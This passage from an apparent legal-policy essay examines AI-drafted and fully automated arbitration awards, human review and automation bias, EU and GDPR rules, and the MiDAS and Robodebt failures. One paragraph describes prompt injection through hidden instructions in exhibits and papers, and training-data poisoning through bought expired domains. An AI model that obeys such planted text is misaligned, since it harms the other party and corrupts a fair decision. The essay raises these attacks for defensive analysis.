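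On the lenient reading, an arbitrator delegates only if she gives up the power to decide. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, and nobody says the clerk decided the case. An arbitrator who reads the file, tests an AI's draft and remains free to reject it keeps that power. Supporters of this reading can add that the legislature removed the ban on giving AI any task that could influence a decision. But if that wording meant the same as "delegate", as the Assembly committee believed, removing it changed nothing.

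The parties' consent matters more under Quebec's rule than under California's. The Quebec ground depends on whether the procedure matched the one the parties agreed to, so parties who knowingly choose an AI draft with human review get what they agreed to. California's text has no exception for consent.

No court has yet interpreted the California law. Its wording seems to favour the strict reading when the arbitrator sees a proposed outcome before she has formed a view, because the system has then made an initial decision. The lenient reading is more persuasive if she has already recorded her findings and uses the tool to write them up or look for gaps. The AAA opposed the bill unless amended, and it doesn't offer binding AI-led awards in California, so an early test case may involve an individual arbitrator's use of a general chatbot.

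Professional guidelines set similar limits. The bill's wording on arbitrators closely follows guidelines that the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center published in 2024, and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, issued its own a year later. Under both, arbitrators may use AI assistance but must make the decision themselves. The guidelines are binding only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, but a court could use them as evidence of what a careful arbitrator does.

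### European rules on oversight and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system rather than the award. It classifies as high-risk any AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The same classification covers AI used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which the preamble explains as meaning procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, as a binding award does. The preamble also says that the final decision must remain a human activity. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category. This exception would probably cover a transcription program but probably not a drafting program.

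Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Another article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role.

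Article 14 requires more than a signature, but it regulates the conditions for good review and sets no minimum for the result. A platform could satisfy much of it with a clear interface and a warning about over-reliance. In Skitka's experiments, a lesson about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not omissions. Article 14's duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

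Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even where a contract or consent allows the decision, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result. Article 22 covers only individuals, so it could protect a joiner who trades in her own name but not a limited company.

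Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a decision even if a person nominally reviews it. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency's score had led a lender to refuse a loan, and the agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no one to question, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have had to.

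An AI draft that an arbitrator almost always signs looks similar, though the comparison has limits. The lender and the agency were separate businesses, and the lender had no file from which to rebuild the score, whereas an arbitrator has the whole record. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the test is whether the human involvement is meaningful and whether the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome. Article 22 clearly does not cover a decision by an arbitrator who reads the exhibits, but it may cover one that the arbitrator signs after two minutes.

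The EU has also revised its directive on out-of-court consumer disputes. In its 2023 proposal, the European Commission accepted that such a procedure might be automated, and gave the parties a right to have a human review the outcome on request. Under this arrangement, the café has to notice the mistake and object, which many people never do.

### Blaming the person who signs

Researchers in several fields have criticised the habit of answering every worry about automation by adding a person. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such a person to the part of a car built to absorb a crash. She argued that after accidents involving complex systems, people tend to overlook the design and blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

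In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe. He recommended that agencies first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

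Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price wrote in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. The purpose might be to correct errors, give reasons, treat people with dignity, slow the process down or take the blame. Someone chosen and equipped for one of these roles may be useless in another. For example, an arbitrator with five business days and a finished draft may give the parties a name and a signature without being well placed to catch a missing defence.

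These arguments have good replies, at least in arbitration. An operator in a failing power plant must act within minutes on confusing instruments, whereas an arbitrator has the record, days to read it and the power to rewrite everything. If she doesn't open Exhibit 3, it is fair to blame her. A person who must sign may also take more care, although the experiments with pilots support this only weakly. Imperfect review can still reduce errors, as the earlier calculations showed, provided that someone measures it.

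The replies depend on working conditions. They hold for an arbitrator who has time, is paid for the hours and works from a draft that links to its evidence, but not for a court attorney who has four minutes per case. Immunity also changes Elish's account. Arbitrators take the blame, and the Quebec judgment will be linked to Jeanniot's name for years, but immunity means they rarely pay damages. Much of the harm falls on the losing party, while the institution that set the deadline and chose the software may bear very little.

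### Records that would show a real review

An institution that wants to defend its awards or its arbitrators needs evidence of what the arbitrators did. In the Quebec case, Santé Québec cited Federal Court rulings about Chinook, a program that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. The Quebec Superior Court found these rulings unhelpful because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. There was no comparable evidence about the arbitrator.

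Most of the useful records would cost little to create on a platform that already stores the draft and the final award.

| Record | What it could show in the drywall case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator's own list of issues, saved before she opens the draft | She knew about the cracked panels from the builder's statement | Whether she decided the point well |
| Log of exhibits and authorities opened | She opened Exhibit 3 before signing | Whether she took in what it said |
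| Comparison of the draft with the final award | She removed the $5,500 and corrected the balance | Whether the parts she kept were right |
| Time spent on the file | Four minutes would be too short to read it | Whether a long session was reading or lunch |
| Reasons for overrides | The email asks for a price and approves nothing | Whether she missed other errors |

No single record is enough, but together they are harder to explain away. If the log shows that the arbitrator never opened Exhibit 3, the award depends on that exhibit, and the final text matches the draft word for word, a court has much stronger evidence than a suspicious delivery date.

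She should also give a short reason for accepting the draft on each point the parties seriously disputed. One sentence naming the exhibit she relied on would be enough. If she has to give reasons only when she departs from the draft, agreeing with it becomes the easier choice, as the Virginia judges' behaviour suggests.

Measurement will distort some of these records. Arbitrators who know that the platform counts minutes and edits may leave a file open without reading it or make trivial changes. The institution can limit the effect by using the records to investigate particular complaints and relying on planted errors to judge how well its reviewers perform in general.

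Confidentiality is the more serious obstacle, since a log of what an arbitrator read and changed comes close to a record of her deliberations. The institution could keep the log sealed and release it only to a judge, who would read it in private once a party had shown a specific reason for doubt. It would have to keep the log at least until the period for challenging the award ends (three months in Quebec and under the US Act), and longer if someone brings a challenge. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Those logs record what the system did, so an institution that also wants proof of what the arbitrator did will have to collect it separately.

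## Deciding without a human: the arguments for and against

An institution can log what its arbitrators read and change, but it still has to pay a qualified person for every case, and some claims are too small to cover that cost. Companies and public bodies already let software settle certain disputes alone, though this is far less common than the publicity about robot judges suggests.

### What already runs without a person

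Online marketplaces have the longest experience with automated dispute resolution. Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed (2026), in *(A)I rest my case*, write that eBay's Resolution Centre handled about 60 million disputes a year at its peak, more than the US civil courts. Much of that work was helping buyers and sellers agree, so not every dispute ended in a ruling. They also report that AI increasingly settles simple insurance claims without a human adjuster. Outsiders can rarely tell how many of these decisions a person reviewed, because companies publish their refund and claims rules more readily than details of their staffing.

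Unlike an arbitrator, a marketplace often holds the buyer's money or can take a refund from the seller's account, so it doesn't need a court to enforce the result. A seller who disagrees has to complain to the platform or sue.

Germany's courts have automated a procedure for unpaid debts. A creditor fills in a form, software processes it, and the debtor receives a payment order that carries the court's seal in place of a signature. By law, the order must include a notice that the court has not examined whether the creditor is owed the money. If the debtor objects within two weeks, the claim can go to an ordinary court. Otherwise the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which the debtor has another two weeks to contest. People can be bound by an order based on a claim that nobody examined. But the software weighs no evidence and uses no language model, and the procedure depends on debtors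 objecting if the claim is wrong.

Horton wrote in *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024) that some countries had begun to let AI systems resolve small claims. The most cited example is Estonia, which press reports in 2019 said was planning a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000. Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in 2022 that no such project had existed.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) does offer a fully automated decision, through its Resolution Simulator, but it is not binding. The AAA announced the simulator in March 2026, and Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, an article for the law firm Dechert, expected it to become available in June. By 19 June, the AAA's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* described it as a tool that one party uses alone to assess a case and prepare for settlement talks. It applies the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to documents-only construction and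 commercial disputes, but its answer depends on what that party uploads. If the drywall firm left out the builder's complaint about cracked panels, the simulated award would probably be $3,200 too favorable to the firm.

Fortuna Arbitration, a US start-up, makes the boldest claim to full automation. LawNext (2025) reported that Fortuna's Arbitrus.ai service, launched that February, would fully replace the human arbitrator, decide within 72 hours and cut the average cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to $10,000. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes. They reported no invented material, no incomplete responses and two sources that didn't support the text. However, a complete, well-sourced decision can still favour the wrong party. Gandall and McLaren also run Fortuna. There appears to be no published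 court decision confirming an Arbitrus award, and no public count of the cases Arbitrus has decided.

### Claims too small for a human decision

The best argument for full automation is that it could decide disputes that nobody decides at present. Suppose a reviewer costs £100 an hour and needs 90 minutes to check a decision properly. The £150 review is less than 4% of the joiner's £4,000 claim, but it costs more than a £120 claim for a kettle that never worked. Without a machine's decision, the kettle's buyer will usually give up and get no decision at all, so a system that is right nine times out of ten could be a large improvement for her.

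This argument depends on a very low price, which existing services don't necessarily offer. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues calculate that an efficient human arbitrator charging $500 an hour could finish a case in 21 hours for $10,500. They call that far below the average and say Arbitrus can do the work for half. A flat $10,000 fee would save only $500 compared with such an arbitrator, and it would exceed the sum in dispute between the joiner and the café.

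The access argument is more convincing when individuals claim against companies than when companies claim against individuals. A cheap procedure helps a debt buyer with 30,000 files much more than it helps the kettle buyer. Very few debt defendants in Los Angeles respond, so faster decisions there would mostly mean faster orders against people who haven't told their side.

Supporters of full automation can also argue that human review may be worthless even when someone pays for it, because, as the earlier calculations showed, it can add more errors than it removes once few drafts are wrong. An institution that has tested its reviewers and found that they make its decisions worse has a good reason to stop reviewing every draft in the same way. It could also try giving them more time or a different task before removing them. No arbitral institution appears to have published such measurements.

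### Human error and consistency

People who decide cases also make mistakes, and irrelevant events can influence them. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues, which found that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break. Eren and Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after a popular university football team lost unexpectedly. This result is harder to dismiss, because the timing of the losses had nothing to do with the defendants.

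Several experiments suggest that language models' decisions vary less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences differed from each other significantly less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, because nobody knows the correct one.

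Gandall and colleagues also see predictability as a benefit. In the system they imagine, a company could ask whether an action was legal and get the answer that would later bind it. Arbitrus doesn't offer this, because answering one side privately might count as partiality under the Federal Arbitration Act.

But these experiments mostly measure whether a model gives similar answers to the same text, and two people with the same complaint will word it differently. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models how legal wording applied to a set of facts. Changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers matched people's judgments only weakly or moderately. The sentencing study by Hu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to irrelevant details. A claimant who writes "it never came" should get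 the same result as one who writes "the seller failed to deliver", so an institution that wants to claim consistency should test its system with reworded claims as well as repeated ones.

### Models in the judge's place

Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared models with sitting federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided an appeal in an international war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

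*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule. It still dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant, though it acknowledged them.

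That article is itself a small example of human review. Claude wrote the draft, which suggested a model could be valuable where emotion might cloud a judge's reasoning. Posner and Saran kept the sentence but added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

The comparison with judges included only 31 judges across four versions, or about eight per version, and American judges seldom handle war crimes. The evidence that sympathy does not affect the model's decisions is stronger than the evidence that precedent does not affect the judges' decisions.

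The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a drier problem that asked participants to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the participant acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota. Some versions called for a fixed rule and others for a flexible standard. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time. Some other models did not, and neither did the federal judges given the same problem in an earlier experiment. The judges' answers were inconsistent and occasionally contained factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture.

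A perfect score on one technical question doesn't show that a model can handle a whole case, because someone had already settled the facts and given the model the relevant law. Posner and Saran also define an error as a departure from the law, but they point out that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion it gives her.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more broadly. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly. Asking the models to give reasons or showing them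 precedents made little difference. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision, but still far more rigid than people.

### Whether the stricter judge is the better one

In the drywall case, the contract required written approval for extra work. Suppose the builder had watched the firm put up the partition, praised it and said nothing about paperwork. A strict reader of the contract would refuse the $5,500. Many arbitrators would look for a reason to award it, and in many places they would find one in the law, such as a doctrine that stops a party from relying on a term after leading the other side to believe it wouldn't.

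Strict enforcement is valuable when two companies have negotiated a clause and set their prices by it. A builder who loses because the arbitrator felt sorry for the other company hasn't received what they bargained for. The case for discretion is stronger when one side wrote the terms and the other clicked "accept". A legal system can choose strict rules and rely on its legislature to change those that work badly, but that takes years and doesn't help people who lose in the meantime.

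In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison is inconclusive because students and judges differ in power as well as experience, and the experiments can't show whether a judge who decides according to sympathy is using wisdom or indulging a preference.

Whichever side of this debate is right, Katz and Zamir's result raises a practical problem. If one line in the instructions can move a model from deciding almost entirely by law to deciding almost entirely by fairness, whoever writes that line sets the balance for every case on the platform. Human arbitrators strike that balance case by case, and one may strike it differently from another. An institution that automates decisions should publish that line so that parties know how the model is instructed to balance law and fairness before they choose it.

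### When one fault reaches every case

An automated system that applies a rule wrongly repeats the error in every case, whereas an arbitrator's misunderstanding affects only the cases she decides. This happened on a very large scale in two government programmes that used automated systems.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. Employers reported wages by quarter, while claimants reported theirs by week. The software could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned money in both months. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times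 the overpayment, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making these automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. In August 2017 it reported the following results:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

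The agency returned about $21 million. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. But the agency still had to reverse nearly half of the findings in which a person had taken part, so the second row matters as much as the first for anyone designing a review.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with annual figures. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year and receives benefits in the second half, when she earns nothing. Averaging her income over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings during all 13 fortnights on benefits. From 2016, the government's system used such averages to raise debts. Officials had often asked the employer before then, but now people had to disprove the debts themselves, with payslips that were sometimes years old.

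The Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been paid incorrectly, but the debts were unlawful because average income can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

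Individual appeals did not stop the department from using averaging. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts based on it. The department complied in those cases and did not appeal, but it kept using averaging for everyone else until November 2019. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not normally public, so others with the same problem had little chance of finding them.

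Both programmes used simple rules, so they provide little evidence of how often a current language model would misread a payslip or a letter. A model could have noticed an explanation that the averaging formula could not use. The failures came from treating silence as an admission, making affected people prove the system wrong, and ignoring the cases in which they succeeded. An institution could repeat these choices with any technology.

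Defenders of automation can fairly reply that a shared fault is easier to repair than the individual habits of many human decision-makers. Once Michigan knew what had gone wrong, it could list the affected decisions and work through them, whereas nobody can redo all the sentences that judges handed down after a football loss. This assumes that someone finds the fault early, which is harder with a language model because its errors may depend on wording, with no formula to inspect. A supplier's update can also change the results in every pending case overnight, and several platforms that rent the same model may share its faults.

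### Parties who write for the system

Lawyers have always adapted their arguments to the judge, but no judge lets one side test its arguments on her beforehand. Lerner advises parties to the AI Arbitrator to organise their submissions with "AI readability in mind" and suggests trying them out on the Resolution Simulator. Much of this advice is harmless, since clear headings and well-ordered exhibits also help human readers. Testing becomes a problem when a party runs 20 versions of the same argument through the simulator and keeps the one that wins, which is easier for a company with hundreds of similar disputes.

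An institution can test how far advocacy alone changes the result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which models of differing ability argue each side and 20 model set-ups judge the same arguments. If a stronger advocate wins more often with the same facts, the richer party can buy an advantage. Skilled advocacy can also sway human judges, so an institution should test both human and AI judges before drawing a conclusion.

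Some tailoring is closer to fraud. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found research papers containing hidden text that instructed AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment. A party could hide a similar instruction in white letters in an exhibit. Software can strip out invisible text, but it will struggle with a sentence that looks like ordinary evidence and pushes the model one way. Manipulation can also begin before a dispute. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel cited computer science research in which an attacker could plant false material in a model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60. No court has reported such an attack on a dispute system. A human reviewer would catch some of these tricks because they don't work on people.

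### Witnesses, reasons and lost skill

Some disputes depend on which of two people is telling the truth. Lerner reports that the AAA considers its own tool "not suitable" for cases with live witnesses or complex facts. Humans have less of an advantage in judging honesty than lawyers tend to assume, because people are bad at detecting lies. But an arbitrator can ask a follow-up question, notice when the answer avoids it, and request missing evidence such as phone records, although nobody does this in small claims decided on documents alone.

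A stronger objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Posner shared this doubt in his lecture, but he said much the same of human judges, whose published opinions give an "official story" that may differ from their motives. The difference is that people can question a judge afterwards, criticise her by name, or decline to appoint her to the next case. In *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026), Evans, a Boston lawyer, calls the absence of such a person an accountability gap. The developer disclaims responsibility for individual outcomes, and the parties may not understand how the system works.

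Legislators could partly close this gap by making the operator liable for losses caused by faults in the system. That might give the builder more recourse than he has today against an arbitrator with immunity, but he would still have no one who had considered his case and could tell him why he lost.

Full automation could also weaken the skills people need to correct it. Early evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out polyps. In colonoscopies done without the system, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. New arbitrators learn by deciding small cases, and if all of those are automated,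 fewer people will be able to judge a large case or audit the system. An institution can slow this loss by keeping a random share of small disputes for human decision, which would also give it data for comparing human and automated decisions.

### How fair people find a machine judge

A losing party is more likely to accept a result if the procedure seemed fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of otherwise identical legal proceedings decided by a human or an AI. Participants rated the human ones as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. In some comparisons, an AI judge with these features seemed no less fair than a human judge without them.

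The preference for humans came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine can't listen or understand. Good evidence of accuracy might therefore change people's minds. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2023), by Yalcin and colleagues, suggests that resistance will last in emotionally complicated cases, where participants' trust in algorithmic judges was especially low. Participants accepted that these judges would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before a human.

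These participants were reading about imaginary disputes and hadn't lost any money. What they found fair also isn't necessarily correct. A company could get better ratings by adding a polite hearing that never affects the outcome. But a real hearing can also improve accuracy. If the system in the shelving dispute had asked the café whether the joiner ever agreed to a reduction, the café would have mentioned the photographed email.

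### Whether a court would enforce the award

Suppose the drywall firm and the builder had agreed to let a machine decide their dispute with no human arbitrator. The machine awards the firm $20,800, and the builder refuses to pay. The firm asks a court to confirm the award under the Federal Arbitration Act, which would turn the award into a court judgment. No US court has clearly settled whether a machine's award can be confirmed under the Act, and scholars disagree.

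Evans argues that a machine can't be an arbitrator under the Federal Arbitration Act. When Congress passed the Act in 1925, an "arbitrator" was a human being, and under recent Supreme Court decisions, judges must give a statute's words the meaning they had when it was passed. The Act also lets a court cancel an award for corruption, partiality or misconduct, grounds that assume the arbitrator is a person. A machine's invented facts or systematic bias might fit none of them, which would leave the losing party with even less protection than usual. He thinks the parties' consent doesn't solve the problem. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties can't expand the Act's grounds for review by contract, and he argues that they shouldn't be able to expand its definition of an arbitrator either.

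Evans's argument from the Act's wording is strong, but parts of it go further than the cases he cites. Two of his main precedents concern the powers of government agencies, and he has to extend them to private contracts. One of the Act's grounds, exceeding the powers the parties gave, might also apply to a machine fairly easily, for example if it awarded money for a claim nobody had made. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* reaches the same conclusion as Evans but stresses the practical point that arbitration works because the state enforces the result, and sophisticated parties are unlikely to choose a procedure whose result a court will ignore.

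The law professor Imre Szalai takes the opposite view in *Stranger Disputes* (2025). The Act doesn't define arbitration, and the merchants who campaigned for its passage wanted fast, flexible procedures. He concludes that an AI's award should be binding and final, even if the parties agreed to use the AI before any dispute arose. Dimitrios Ioannidis, whom Evans also discusses, likewise treats the parties' choice as decisive. Szalai nevertheless considers AI arbitrators inappropriate for some disputes, including those involving consumers and workers.

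Horton agrees with Evans about the text but concludes that each state can decide for itself how to treat machine awards. If the Act covers only decisions by a person, it neither makes machine awards enforceable nor stops the states from regulating them. He told Bloomberg Government that a state's complete ban could conflict with federal law unless the Supreme Court ruled that the Act excludes automation. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told the same outlet that enforcement is questionable if no human signs off on the award.

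Evans and Horton seem to read the current statute better, though Szalai's argument may be a better guide to what a modern statute should allow. If the court refused, the firm might still have a remedy. Evans accepts that the agreement can bind the parties as a contract, as an agreement to toss a coin would. The firm could sue the builder for breaking it, but that would mean bringing the ordinary lawsuit that arbitration was supposed to avoid.

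Some other countries' laws are more explicit. France's code of civil procedure requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons. England's Arbitration Act says an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends when the arbitrator dies, which is hard to apply to software.

An award may still be open to doubt even if a human signs it. Evans would treat it as machine-made if the human only checks for obvious errors, lacks the time or information to judge the draft, or faces pressure from the institution not to depart from it. He considers the AAA's current procedure permissible because its arbitrators have the expertise and authority to change the draft. The AAA's published figures don't show whether they also have the time.

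### Automation with a human appeal

A compromise between human review of every case and full automation is to let the machine decide small disputes alone, provided that the parties know this and agree to it, and that either can ask a human to review the result. Parts of this model already exist in law. The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove posts or suspend accounts automatically, but a user can complain, and the platform may not decide that complaint solely by automated means. German administrative law allows fully automated decisions only where a statute permits them and the authority has no discretion.

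Consent is the hardest part to get right. In *Forced Robot Arbitration*, Horton expects companies to write AI arbitration into terms that customers rarely read, as they already do with ordinary arbitration. Evans would require specific agreement, not just a clause in a standard form. Yet cheap decisions matter most for small claims, which are mostly consumer claims, where Szalai thinks AI arbitrators don't belong. A rule that binds only the company would ease this conflict. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service works this way with human decisions, which bind a bank or insurer only if the customer accepts them. With AI, a customer could accept the system's decision or take the claim to a person, and the company would have agreed in advance to be bound by either outcome.

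Whether a dispute is low-stakes depends on more than the sum, because a £300 deduction from wages may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a dispute over the same amount is only a nuisance to two wholesalers. An institution could set a financial limit for automated decisions and also exclude allegations of fraud, disputed testimony, and any order that would cost a person their home or job. It should also exclude cases in which the defendant never answered, because silence isn't consent and, as the earlier arithmetic showed, an appeal that few people use corrects few errors.

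The appeal works only if it is easy to make. The notice should say in plain language what the system found and which document each sum came from, so the café could see at once that its email was missing. Objecting should take a few minutes and cost nothing, or very little if the institution needs to discourage hopeless appeals. The platform should hold the money until the deadline passes. The person who hears the appeal should read the file before seeing the machine's decision, and she needs the power to replace that decision.

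Robodebt shows why the institution must also learn from successful appeals. If an arbitrator finds that the system misreads photographed emails, the institution has to do more than correct the café's award. It has to search for other decisions with photographed exhibits, reopen those that may be wrong and suspend the system for such cases until the supplier repairs it. Its rules could set the trigger in advance, for instance by requiring it to suspend automatic decisions whenever serious errors in a monthly random sample exceed a published limit.

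Enforcement remains a problem in the United States, because no human would have signed the decisions that the parties don't appeal. The parties could instead agree to treat the machine's figure as a proposed settlement, which becomes a binding contract if both accept it in writing. If either doesn't, a human arbitrator decides the dispute from the beginning and issues an award that a court can confirm.
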